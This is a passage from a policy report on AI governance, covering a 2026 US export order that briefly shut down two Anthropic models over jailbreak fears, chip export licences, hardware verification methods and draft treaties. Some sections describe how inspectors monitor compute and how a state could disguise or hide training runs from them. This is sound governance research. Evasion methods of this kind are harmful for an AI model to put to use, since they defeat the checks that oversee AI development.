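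Of the twenty jurisdictions in the sample, seventeen, all outside the EU, impose no binding duty on model developers to evaluate their models. Several jurisdictions have set up bodies that can test models, but almost none of the evaluation bodies in the sample can act on what they find. An agreement that relied on each country's existing law to check developers would therefore be relying on laws that contain plenty of relevant terms but give authorities very little power.

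Schwab and colleagues think countries can close many of these gaps before they agree internationally on which abilities to prohibit. Anton Leicht, whose work they discuss, is more sceptical. He argues that using middle powers' domestic law to constrain frontier development was never very effective and is now counterproductive, and that these countries should concentrate on how people deploy AI. The mapping partly supports him, since most of the duties in it fall on deployers, platforms and other firms that regulators already supervised. But it records only what governments have enacted, not what they could enact, and the EU has shown that a jurisdiction without a leading developer can still put duties on foreign ones.

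The paper excludes the United States and China, companies' voluntary commitments, court rulings, and defence and national security, where much of the law is unpublished. Its data end on 30 July 2026, three days before the Commission gained its power to enforce the EU's rules on general-purpose models, so the mapping covers duties on paper but not how well anyone enforces them.

### The order against Fable and Mythos

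The clearest case of a government stopping a frontier model came through export law. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national could use its new Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, whether abroad, in the United States or on Anthropic's own staff. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from Americans in that time, so it turned both models off for everyone.

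The government feared that a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, might give users access to Fable's ability to find flaws in software. Anthropic replied that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, and that other public models could find the same flaws. It warned that applying this standard to every developer would essentially stop releases of frontier models. The company had an interest in saying so, but it also acknowledged that probably no developer can make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks. If that is right, a rule requiring a model's withdrawal after any jailbreak amounts to a ban.

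The Commerce Department's order came ten days after the president signed Executive Order 14409 with its assurance about licensing. The order did not directly contradict that assurance, which says only that its own section of the executive order does not authorise a mandatory licence. The department relied on other law, and Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out its two grounds. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the department tell a company that it needs a licence because its product might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

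Both grounds look weak for an order this broad. The regulation on military intelligence applies to particular countries, while the order covered every foreigner. The department also had to treat the use of a model as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user sends a question and receives an answer without seeing the model's weights. The department has said that potential access to a technology isn't a release of it. Its best reply is probably that a rival can distill the model by asking it an enormous number of questions and training its own model on the answers. But the export rules don't treat giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program as an export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct its source code.

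Mayer Brown notes that three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, also say that using software over the internet isn't an export. Congress has been considering a Remote Access Security Act to give the department the power to control such use, which suggests the department doesn't already have it. An American company with staff in Canada sued over the order on 23 June, but the government withdrew the order a week later, so a court may never decide the question.

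The restrictions ended in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick let certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos. On 30 June he lifted the controls on both Mythos and Fable after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on procedures for these and future models. He warned that he could reimpose the controls if the company broke its promises or circumstances changed (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Fable returned worldwide on 1 July, but at first only selected American organisations could use Mythos (Enterprise AI World, *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*).

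This amounts to a conditional licence for one company. The US government took three weeks to obtain duties to report and cooperate, without a new statute, much faster than any law in the table. But the terms depend on a letter that the next commerce secretary could withdraw and on legal authority that a court might reject, so another government could not safely give up anything in return for them.

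R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* objects that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint, such as a shipment with serial numbers. The events of 12 June partly contradict this. The developer's servers are a chokepoint for a model that people use over the internet, and Anthropic cut off access worldwide by midnight, although it had no way to tell one user from another. The objection is much stronger for a model whose weights anyone can download.

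### How allies reacted

The leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, met in France from 15 to 17 June, and access to American models became a main topic. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, told the meeting that both sides had a "mutual interest" in Europeans using the best models safely, according to The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026). French President Emmanuel Macron said nobody would buy American AI if they feared a sudden shutdown, Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* reported. The leaders discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners", either countries or companies, access to advanced models.

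Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney said the episode showed a need to "build out and diversify" (Chan, 2026, *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*). Canada had already announced a plan to help like-minded countries develop an alternative to the large AI companies. Semafor's *US’ Mythos restrictions heighten EU tech fears* reported that European leaders called for frontier models of their own. Researchers were divided on that approach. In The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*, Konrad Rieck of the Technical University of Berlin said Europe must build capable models itself, while Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe couldn't compete with Fable or Mythos and should instead secure access through contracts and credible trade threats.

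The trusted-partner talks achieved little in the following months. The EU joined Pax Silica in late June, and its senior digital official, Roberto Viola, made guaranteed access to American chips and models his main request. He returned with nothing, according to *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* (Reiners, 2026). Reiners thinks Europeans have exaggerated the danger of a cut-off. He sees the order as a hurried response to a supposed jailbreak, made with the only tool available, and thinks Washington has better ways to coerce its allies than shutting down its most profitable companies. He still recommends that the United States guarantee access, because fear of a cut-off makes cheap, downloadable Chinese models more attractive.

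His reading of the motive is plausible, but allies have to plan for what Washington can do as well as what it intends. If several of them respond by building frontier models, a future agreement will have to include more developers and governments. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, more competing teams usually mean less safety. A trusted-partner scheme could have the opposite effect if it guaranteed access to any country that adopted agreed safety rules. But the allies' requests in June were about access and independence, and the published accounts don't mention safety rules as part of the bargain.

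### Chip licences and what they ask for

Chip licences have a longer record. The United States has required them for advanced AI chips bound for China since October 2022. In January 2025 the Biden administration tried to extend the system to most of the world through its AI Diffusion Rule. The rule would have capped how many chips most countries could buy, allowed more for operators that met security standards, and required licences to export the weights of the most capable closed models. The Trump administration dropped it in May 2025. The rule was the closest the United States has come to a general policy of offering chips in return for safeguards, although those safeguards were mainly against theft and smuggling.

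Since then the government has made such bargains one at a time. In November 2025 it let companies in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips if they met security and reporting requirements, and both accepted those terms. Export conditions can therefore change the behavior of a foreign buyer that badly wants American chips and has few other sources.

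China is a harder case. Reiners explains that the Trump administration relaxed its chip controls in 2025 on the reasoning that restricting sales to China would only hand the market to Huawei, the country's leading chipmaker. A January 2026 rule on Nvidia's H200 chip limits shipments to China to half of what the company sells to American customers. Exporters must also screen buyers and rule out military use, in addition to the laboratory tests and 25 per cent tariff described earlier.

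None of those conditions requires a Chinese company to test its models or limit a training run. The Commerce Department could add one, since it already decides licences case by case and attaches terms to them. But it relaxed the controls on the grounds that withholding chips mainly helps Huawei. If that is right, a threat to withhold them won't persuade China to accept inspections. If China does need the chips, the United States has been giving up leverage in exchange for money and market share. The tighter rule of November 2026 suggests that some officials still believe in that leverage, but nobody has tested it, because Bessent refused to link chips with the talks.

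### A halt at home and a ban abroad

The AI Data Center Moratorium Act, which Senator Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced on 25 March 2026, would use chip exports to persuade other countries to adopt safeguards. It would immediately halt the construction of AI data centres in the United States until federal safeguards ensured that AI was safe, that workers shared the gains, and that data centres didn't raise electricity prices or damage the environment. It would also ban exports of AI computing equipment to countries without comparable safeguards. The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) says this would "stop a global race".

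The argument that a halt at home and an export ban would draw in other countries has some force. American companies design most of the best AI chips, so a country that wanted them would have a strong reason to pass safety laws. The halt would also make the demand more credible, because the United States would be asking others to accept a restriction it had already imposed on itself. The export ban resembles the Montreal Protocol's trade clause, including its exemption for any country with adequate rules. But under the Protocol a meeting of the parties decides who qualifies, whereas here American officials would decide, and after June 2026 many governments would not trust them to be consistent.

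Very few countries would qualify at first. If adequate safeguards included a binding duty on developers to evaluate their models, the mapping by Schwab and colleagues suggests that, of the twenty jurisdictions, only the EU and its members could qualify, and they would still have to meet the tests on workers and the environment. Japan, South Korea, Britain and Taiwan would lose access until they changed their laws. China would feel less pressure than these allies because existing controls already deny it the best chips. Many of the chips are made in Taiwan, so the ban would also have to cover goods made abroad with American technology, as the current controls do.

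Opponents argue that the bill would let other countries overtake the United States. Existing data centres would keep running during a halt to construction, so the American lead would shrink gradually. Suppose the United States had 100 units of computing power and a rival had 20. If the rival's capacity grew by 50 per cent a year while America's stayed the same, the rival would catch up in about four years. If the export ban halved that growth to 25 per cent, it would take a little over seven. The bill's effect therefore depends heavily on how much the ban slows countries that refuse to adopt safeguards, which is hard to predict because China makes its own chips. Gan's simulations also suggest that a leader that slows down alone risks losing its lead.

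The bill's sponsors quote Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic in support of slowing down. Hassabis said in January 2026 that he would back a pause if he knew other countries and companies would also pause, and Amodei said in February that he favoured trying to slow down if other countries did too. The bill's halt, however, would begin immediately, whatever other countries or companies did. Congress could bring the bill closer to their positions by delaying the halt until China or another named country adopted a matching one. But much of the bill's support comes from local opposition to data centres, which doesn't depend on what China does. More than 100 communities had already passed their own moratoriums by March, according to the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders.

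The bill has little chance of becoming law while Trump is president, even though Democrats will control both chambers from January. He wants more data centres and has said that China "could not be happier" about American opposition to them, CBS News reported.

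## What technical studies show about checking compliance

Most AI rules rely on companies to report how much computation they use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU, the United States and Britain all lacked an independent technical way to check these reports. A domestic regulator can manage without such a check for a while, because it can demand a company's records, question its staff and punish false statements.

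A rival government can do none of this, and it has to assume that the other state may help its companies cheat. A state can forge records, silence employees and keep foreign aircraft out of its airspace. In the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) therefore looked for methods that would work even against a state determined to hide a violation. Inspectors would have to confirm both that the state had described its declared computing accurately and that it had no undeclared computing. A state that wanted to cheat would choose whichever violation inspectors were less likely to catch. If they would catch 90 per cent of false declarations but only 30 per cent of hidden data centres, the chance of detection is 30 per cent, slightly less than the 32 per cent needed in Gan's example.

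The checks can be useful without being unbreakable. Ansari argues that a state laboratory could defeat the protections on a single chip but could hardly do so on thousands, so the aim should be to make tampering leave evidence, as nuclear inspectors' seals do. He is more worried about a state planting a flaw in a whole production run. Evidence of tampering deters a state that fears exposure, but not one that is willing to break the agreement openly.

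### Registries, inspections and usage reports

In a chip registry, the manufacturer gives each advanced AI chip an identity number, and every later owner records its sale, shipment and installation. This chain of custody lets an inspector compare the chips in a data centre with the register. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, think this is feasible because so few firms make the chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC produces almost all advanced logic chips, and three firms produce the fast memory they need.

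Chips already sold are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research organisation Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but that its search for large data centres located only about 15 per cent of the total. They expect that further work could trace many of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. Smuggling adds to the problem. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an American case in which a network used false shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about eight months.

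Inspectors would visit declared sites, count the chips and install their own cameras. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) recommends pointing the cameras at the chips to show whether anyone has added, removed or altered them. Inspection has the longest record of any method in arms control, but it reveals much less about what the hardware is computing than about what hardware is present.

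It also works only at sites the inspectors know about. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably spot a data centre that draws 10 megawatts, because its cooling equipment is unusually large. That is enough power for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single study, in which software found every site above that size in the sample and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better, but the estimate assumes that nobody is hiding the site, and Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

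Sites of those sizes could train models that reach existing compute thresholds. In a typical training run, an H100 performs roughly 4 × 10^14 FLOP a second, so 10,000 of them would reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about a month. A site with 1,000 chips, which satellites might well miss, would take less than ten months.

Usage reports are the cheapest method. For billing, cloud companies already record how many chips each customer uses, for how long and with what network connections. A regulator can multiply chip-hours by the chip's speed to estimate the size of a training run. The method misses chips that a developer owns, and a customer can divide a run among several providers. Ansari cites a calculation that someone could have split the training of BLOOM, an open model from 2022, into 58 pieces of 10^22 FLOP each. Regulators would therefore have to pool their reports, across borders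 if the providers were in different countries.

### Location checks and expiring chip licences

A location check measures how long a chip takes to answer a message. A server at a known place sends the chip a random challenge, and the chip signs its reply with a key that only it holds. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must have come from less than 1,500 kilometres away. Such a reply to a server in Singapore would rule out Beijing, some 4,500 kilometres away, but not neighbouring Malaysia. Using several servers narrows the area. Ansari reports an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost under $1 million over several years.

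*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a study based on a workshop of hardware, machine-learning and policy researchers, identified the main weaknesses of this method. It fails if the owner can extract the secret key, and a network operator who helps the owner cheat can distort the timing. The second problem is much more serious between rival states, since each can influence its own network operators. Some secure data centres also have no outside connection.

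Location checks are the hardware method closest to becoming American law. The Chip Security Act would require chipmakers to track advanced chips through inspections, company statements or location signals. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirement "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", but Representative Bill Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said they could do it (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Around the start of December 2026, Nvidia said it would require some foreign cloud companies to use its tracking technology (The Standard, *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*). Congressional leaders then agreed to put the bill into the annual defence package, though both chambers still had to pass it (Eastland,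 *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). An American tracking system could later give a treaty's inspectors data, but China would have little reason to trust Nvidia's reports unless it could check the method itself.

Expiring chip licences go further because they can stop a chip from working. Each licence is a digital code, separate from the export licences discussed earlier, that an authority signs to let one particular chip do a set amount of work. The chip checks the signature, counts its own operations, and slows down or stops when the allowance runs out. If each licence covered 10^21 FLOP, or about a month's work for an H100, a developer with 10,000 chips could perform only about 10^25 FLOP before it had to request more.

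Intel already sells a product that unlocks features on its processors after payment, so locking chip features behind a licence works commercially. Nobody has shown that the lock would withstand an owner who had the chip in a laboratory and a strong reason to break it. The politics may be harder than the engineering. China is unlikely to install chips that the US government could switch off, and American companies would object to a Chinese veto. Some designs would require several governments to approve each licence, but no one has worked out the details.

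### Proofs of what a chip computed

The methods above establish where chips are and how much computing they can do. An agreement that banned only some training would also need evidence of what the chips had computed.

One approach uses a training transcript, which consists of copies of the model saved regularly during training and a record of the data used. The developer gives inspectors a digital fingerprint of each copy so that it can't alter the copies later without being detected. The inspectors choose segments of the training run at random, rerun them on computers that both sides trust, and check that the results match. If 5 per cent of the segments were false and a rerun always exposed a false one, 60 random checks would find at least one about 95 per cent of the time. Existing schemes don't guarantee that a rerun will expose a false segment. Inspectors also can't use a transcript to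 detect a training run that the developer never declared.

Another approach uses the chip itself to produce evidence. The H100 has a secure area that can sign a statement about the software it is running without revealing the model. Ansari found in April 2026 that these features didn't yet cover work spread across many chips, which is how developers train frontier models. Inspectors would also have to know which chips took part in a training run. O'Gara and colleagues discuss chips that would connect only to an approved group, but chips in large clusters fail often, so the system would need a safe way to admit replacements.

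Zero-knowledge proofs are a mathematical alternative that lets a company prove it ran a stated computation without revealing the model or the data. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, measured six systems for producing these proofs and found that they still required a lot of computation. The most demanding operation varied with the system and the length of the input, so speeding up one operation wouldn't necessarily help much overall.

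### The April 2026 feasibility ratings

Ansari rated 20 hardware methods. In the table below, "near term" means a method needs engineering but no basic research, and "needs research" means it is plausible but has no working prototype. The last column gives the setting for which he singled out a method.

| Method | Readiness | Best fit |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' usage records | Now | Domestic |
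| Software that classifies workloads | Now with cooperative operators; near term against cheats | Domestic |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Near term | Domestic |
| Power monitoring | Now for rough detection; near term for identifying AI | Treaty |
| Counting operations on the chip | Needs research | Treaty |
| Location checks | Near term in software; needs research for tamper-resistant hardware | Bilateral |
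| Chip registry | Near term; analysis of trade data now | Treaty |
| Secure areas on chips | Needs research | Domestic |
| Proof of training | Needs research | Treaty |
| Separate monitoring processor in a sealed case | Needs research | Treaty |
| Signed reports from chips | Near term with commercial features; needs research against states | Bilateral |
| Joint approval of training runs by several governments | Speculative | Treaty |
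| Physical inspection | Now | Treaty |
| Cutting off cloud customers | Now | Domestic |
| Limits on connections between chips | Near term outside the chip; speculative on it | None singled out |
| Off-switches in chips | Needs research | Treaty |
| Remote disabling | Needs research; speculative politically | Bilateral |
| Export controls | Now | Bilateral |
| Compute licensing | Now for reporting; needs research for enforcement by chips | Domestic |
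| Controls on chip factories and their equipment | Now in part; near term for a full system | Bilateral and treaty |

A domestic regulator can start with records that companies already keep. Two rival states need methods that don't depend on trusting each other's companies. A treaty with an inspection body needs the strongest evidence, and Ansari concludes that the methods it most needs are the least mature, which is true of on-chip counting, proof of training and off-switches. But he also rates physical inspection and rough power monitoring as usable now, and chip registries as nearly usable. A treaty could therefore begin with those three if its members accepted less certainty at first.

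The ratings are one author's reading of published work, and he didn't test the devices or survey experts. He cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip methods, and another four years to get them into enough data centres. Work that began in 2026 would finish between about 2031 and 2034. Such requirements are enforceable because chipmaking is concentrated today, and in Ansari's rough scenarios that concentration lasts until somewhere between 2032 and 2036.

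### What prototypes have demonstrated

When Ansari wrote, no published study had measured how often power monitoring would raise false alarms. Later in 2026, two studies began to do so.

For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo attached a current sensor to one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 930 five-second traces, covering 17 language models and 25 non-AI tasks. His software distinguished training, ordinary use of a model and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, including for models it had not seen. That is a strong result for one chip, but at a site with 10,000 chips, the software would mislabel about 300 in any single reading if errors were random, so inspectors would have to combine many readings. Gargiulo also recorded 680 traces while trying to disguise training as ordinary use. In November, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU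 Supply Current* (2026) addressed the related problem of checking such readings against what an operator had declared.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, studied whole data centres. The chips in a large training run repeat the same cycle of work together, which gives the site's power use a rhythm that a fairly simple meter can detect. On simulated data, their method identified at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. They tried eight ways of hiding the rhythm, and only one worked. At its strongest, it hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute readings, but a full day's readings still exposed at least 87 per cent of the runs disguised this way.

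In small experiments, the successful disguise also nearly doubled the computation needed to reach the same result, and at worst multiplied it by about 3.7. At those rates, a cheat who wanted the equivalent of 10^25 FLOP would have to use between 1.9 × 10^25 and 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP. This is probably the most encouraging result for a treaty so far, because the meter doesn't depend on the operator's honesty. The meter still needs a trial at a real data centre, where cooling systems, equipment faults and other customers' work would complicate the signal.

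Readings from the chip's own software are easier to collect. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) tested a classifier that uses readings chips already produce. It cites an earlier method that identified ordinary model use with 87 to 93 per cent accuracy but made the work take at least 13 times as long, which no commercial operator would accept. Gargiulo notes that an operator can fake or replay a chip's own readings. These readings may therefore suit a domestic regulator, but a rival state would want a meter it had examined itself.

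Several of the most ambitious proposals exist only as specifications. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie and colleagues, 2025) describes the separate monitoring processor listed in the table and suggests starting with seals and cameras on existing chips. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) lists what the processor would have to do, from keeping accurate time to resisting attack. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gives a schematic design for a device that would record a cluster's network traffic, but leaves the search for undeclared chips to other methods.

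Baker and colleagues think states could eventually combine six largely independent sources of evidence: chip features, network recorders, physical sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence. The last three need no new technology. How well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are, which is hard to predict for a secret state project.

### National records and the secrets in the way

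National licensing, taxes and public stakes could each supply records that help inspectors. Researchers have paid little attention to the financial records. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, seven include a chip registry and five include reports on computing use, but only two include financial intelligence.

| National record | Possible use | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
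| Notices and test documents under the EU AI Act | Compare declared training with chip counts and power use | Trade secrets about how the model works |
| Incident and internal-use reports under state laws | Learn about models that a company doesn't sell | Details of security flaws not yet fixed |
| Export licence files | Fill gaps in a chip registry | Confidential customer information |
| Tax records of chip purchases, or meter readings under a tax on computation | Check whether a company has more chips than it declared | Tax secrecy |
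| Board papers, where a public stake comes with a board seat | Learn about planned data centres and training runs | Directors' duty of confidentiality |

None of these records would convince a rival on its own, because the state that handed it over could have altered it. They are more useful together. Suppose a company's tax records show 50,000 chips and the registry lists the same number, but inspectors count only 40,000 at the declared sites. The inspectors can then ask specifically about the other 10,000. To avoid such a discrepancy, a state would have to falsify several sets of records consistently, including some kept by foreign suppliers.

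Many of the records needed to check compliance don't exist yet. Lee and Hedlin pointed out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* (October 2026) that no American federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents, and that in China several agencies share the oversight. The consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that the planned incident channel depends on mandatory reporting in both countries. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (War on the Rocks, 2026) noted that the arrangements the two governments announced in September contain no means of verification.

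Secrecy will limit what inspectors can see even where good records exist. A developer's most valuable secrets are its model weights, training methods and data, and it could lose its lead if they leaked to a foreign competitor. Governments also use commercial data centres for military and intelligence work, and a complete register of chips would give an enemy a list of targets. One draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would allow less physical access and more automated checking at sensitive sites.

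Inspectors may be able to check compliance without seeing secrets. They could rerun training segments on a sealed computer that reports only whether the results match, or collect power readings instead of code. But a state that is hiding a violation will also ask to limit inspectors' access, and inspectors may find it hard to tell a real secret from an excuse.

### What compute thresholds miss

A threshold based on training computation catches large training runs, but it becomes less useful as developers learn to get the same ability from less computation. If the amount needed for a dangerous ability halved every year, a run that takes 10,000 chips today would take 1,250 after three years. Regulators could lower the threshold, but they would then be looking for sites that are hard to tell from ordinary buildings, and the rule would cover many more universities and small companies. Koopmanschap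 and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail first as thresholds drop. Tracking new chips and monitoring known ones should keep working longer, because they deal with each chip individually.

Developers can also make a model more capable without a large training run by distilling a larger model into a smaller one, adjusting an existing model, or letting a model compute for longer each time someone uses it. Adjusting a model typically takes less than 1 per cent of the original training computation, according to research that Ansari cites. Gomes adds that removing a downloadable model's safeguards takes so little computation that no training threshold would catch it. Rules on testing and release would have to deal with those risks, but such rules can do little about copies people have already downloaded.

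Spreading a training run across sites could also make compliance harder to check. Ansari cites start-ups that have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on computers on different continents, using ordinary internet connections. Frontier models are much larger, and it isn't clear whether the technique can work for them. If it can, inspectors could see several modest clusters without realising that they are all part of one training run. O'Gara and colleagues think this would most weaken limits on cluster size and checks on what a cluster computed. Location checks and expiring licences should be less affected, since they apply to each chip wherever it is, but they would have to cover far more chips in far more countries.

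## Designs that join national measures to an agreement

Inspectors who find a breach need someone to report it to and a rule about what happens next. Several published designs try to provide both by linking the rules governments set for companies at home with the promises governments make to each other. Most rely on licensing and control over chips. Three rely partly on ownership, and none relies on a tax to restrain training.

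### Certifying states instead of companies

An international body could check governments and leave them to regulate the companies. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed such a body, the International AI Organization (IAIO). It would certify states that had passed agreed safety rules and could enforce them. The paper models this jurisdictional certification on the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) and the UN agencies for civil aviation and shipping.

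Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* that a small group of major governments could start a regime with even a very partial consensus. These governments would agree on minimum standards, write them into national law and let an International AI Organization assess the result. Certified states would then ban imports of products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states. They could also stop selling those states chips and other inputs.

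The standards might require three kinds of licence. A developer would need one for any model trained with more than about 10^24 FLOP, and would have to describe its data, training method and hardware before training began. Large developers would also need a company licence, which would depend on their security and past conduct. Data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would need a licence too, and would lose it if they sold computing power to unlicensed developers. A developer without a licence would therefore have to find a data centre willing to risk losing its own.

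Aviation already works partly like this. The United States can bar a country's airlines if that country's regulator does not meet the UN aviation agency's standards, and China accepts foreign flight-crew licences only if they meet those standards.

The most original part of Trager and colleagues' proposal is to make the trade bans a condition of certification. Normally, each government has to decide whether to punish a state that breaks an agreement, and each would prefer the others to bear the cost. Under the proposal, if thirty states have such bans in their laws and the IAIO withdraws a country's certificate, all thirty bans take effect without a new vote. A government that wanted to keep trading with that country would have to change its own law and risk losing its own certificate.

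This arrangement's weakness is that it depends on the largest markets. If a key state left, the others would have to cut off trade with it or drop the rule. Trager and colleagues accept that a few departures could set off a cascade of others.

The import ban would also be much harder to apply to software than to aircraft. A factory in a certified country might design a pump with a downloaded Chinese model, and a customs officer would have no way to tell. A narrower ban on selling access to uncertified models seems more workable, though it would do little against a state that wanted AI mainly for its own use.

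### Belfield's four institutions

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a plan that borrows from nuclear rather than aviation rules. It includes four institutions, which governments could build one after another.

The first is domestic licensing. Companies would start by notifying their government of large training runs. Later they would submit risk assessments, and eventually they might need approval before training and again before release. Data centres would report usage and admit auditors. A company that refused to comply would not be allowed to accumulate the chips it needed.

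An International AI Agency would then align and check these national systems. It would set standards, monitor compliance and share the benefits of AI, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) both promotes nuclear power and inspects nuclear facilities. Unlike the IAIO, the agency might inspect data centres itself. Belfield expects this to come slowly, after joint testing by national safety institutes and some remote monitoring. The IAEA adopted its model agreement on inspections more than a decade after it was founded.

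Under the third institution, a Secure Chips Agreement, members would export large quantities of advanced chips only to states that the agency had found compliant. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has a similar rule for nuclear material. Only a few governments would have to take part at first, because the essential suppliers are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. A chip registry could begin with reports from six companies. A state that lost its compliant status would keep the chips it had, but they would soon fall behind newer ones, and it could regain access to new chips by complying.

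Finally, the United States and its allies would set up a public-private partnership to train frontier models. It would start as a pilot, grow if the pilot went well, and absorb the remaining frontier projects. Belfield thinks such a project could be safer and more legitimate than one run by a large technology company or a single state.

The order of these steps is a problem for an agreement between rivals. Belfield thinks the agency would more likely consist of American allies without China, and agreements with adversaries are the last phase of the joint project. China would therefore face a finished system it had no part in designing. It might accept the terms to get chips, but it might equally spend the years before then building its own chip supply.

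### A treaty with a trigger

Scholefield and colleagues recommend a conditional AI safety treaty under which auditors examine a developer's model, protection against theft and risk management when a training run passes a compute threshold. If an international network of AI safety institutes then finds the risk unacceptable, it can pause development. A government that considers the danger remote gives up little by signing, because it doesn't expect a pause.

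Even the first trigger is contentious. In the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed, it ranges 10,000-fold, from 10^21 FLOP in a treaty drafted by Miotti and Wasil to 10^25 FLOP in a proposal from the campaign group PauseAI. Some proposals add further thresholds. Bilge's proposal would reserve training above 10^23 FLOP for a joint international laboratory and prohibit all training above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

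The second trigger is harder to agree on because tests can't yet establish that a model is safe, as Britain's AI safety institute has said. Righetti, whose work the review discusses, argues that a model which fails a test of dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but that a model which passes isn't necessarily dangerous. Suppose 5 of every 100 models are dangerous, and a test flags four of those five but also 10 per cent of the safe ones. It would flag about 13 or 14 models, four of them dangerous. A developer facing a pause could reasonably argue that its model was a false alarm.

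The outcome would then depend largely on who has to prove what. Righetti wants tests clear enough to persuade policymakers that a model is dangerous. Miotti and Wasil want developers to show that their models are safe. Under present methods, that requirement could turn the conditional pause into something close to a ban. Scholefield and colleagues would address the uncertainty by auditing security and management as well as the model, and by allowing the tests to change as research improves. That makes a bad decision less likely, but signatories would still be promising to obey a judgement without having agreed on the standard behind it.

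Each signatory would also need new domestic law giving some authority the power to stop a company when the network called for it. The mapping of twenty jurisdictions found that almost none of their evaluation bodies can act on what they discover.

### A halt led by the United States and China

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It would stop the largest training runs now, without waiting for a test to show danger. MIRI's researchers believe that superintelligence built with current methods could kill everyone, and that even a 10 per cent chance of this would justify a halt that might last decades.

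The halt would work through domestic law, since each party would have to prohibit and prevent the banned work on its own territory. Nobody could train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP, the threshold that would trigger a licence under certification. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which the draft uses for comparison, took about four and five times that limit. Training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and could use only techniques on an approved list, while further training of an existing model could not exceed 10^23 FLOP.

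Any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. At the typical speed used earlier, 16 chips would reach 10^22 FLOP in 18 days but would need about five years to reach 10^24. Someone could therefore hide a small run that needed approval, but could hardly hide a banned one.

The MIRI draft would also restrict research. The computation needed to reach a given ability falls each year to roughly a third of what it was the year before. At that rate, after three years developers could use the permitted maximum to reach abilities that take about 27 times as much computation today. MIRI's researchers see no way to keep a fixed limit useful unless this progress stops. They expect only thousands or tens of thousands of people to have the relevant skills, which would help governments check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers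 and intelligence. In the United States, restricting research would probably face a more serious free-speech challenge than limiting chips.

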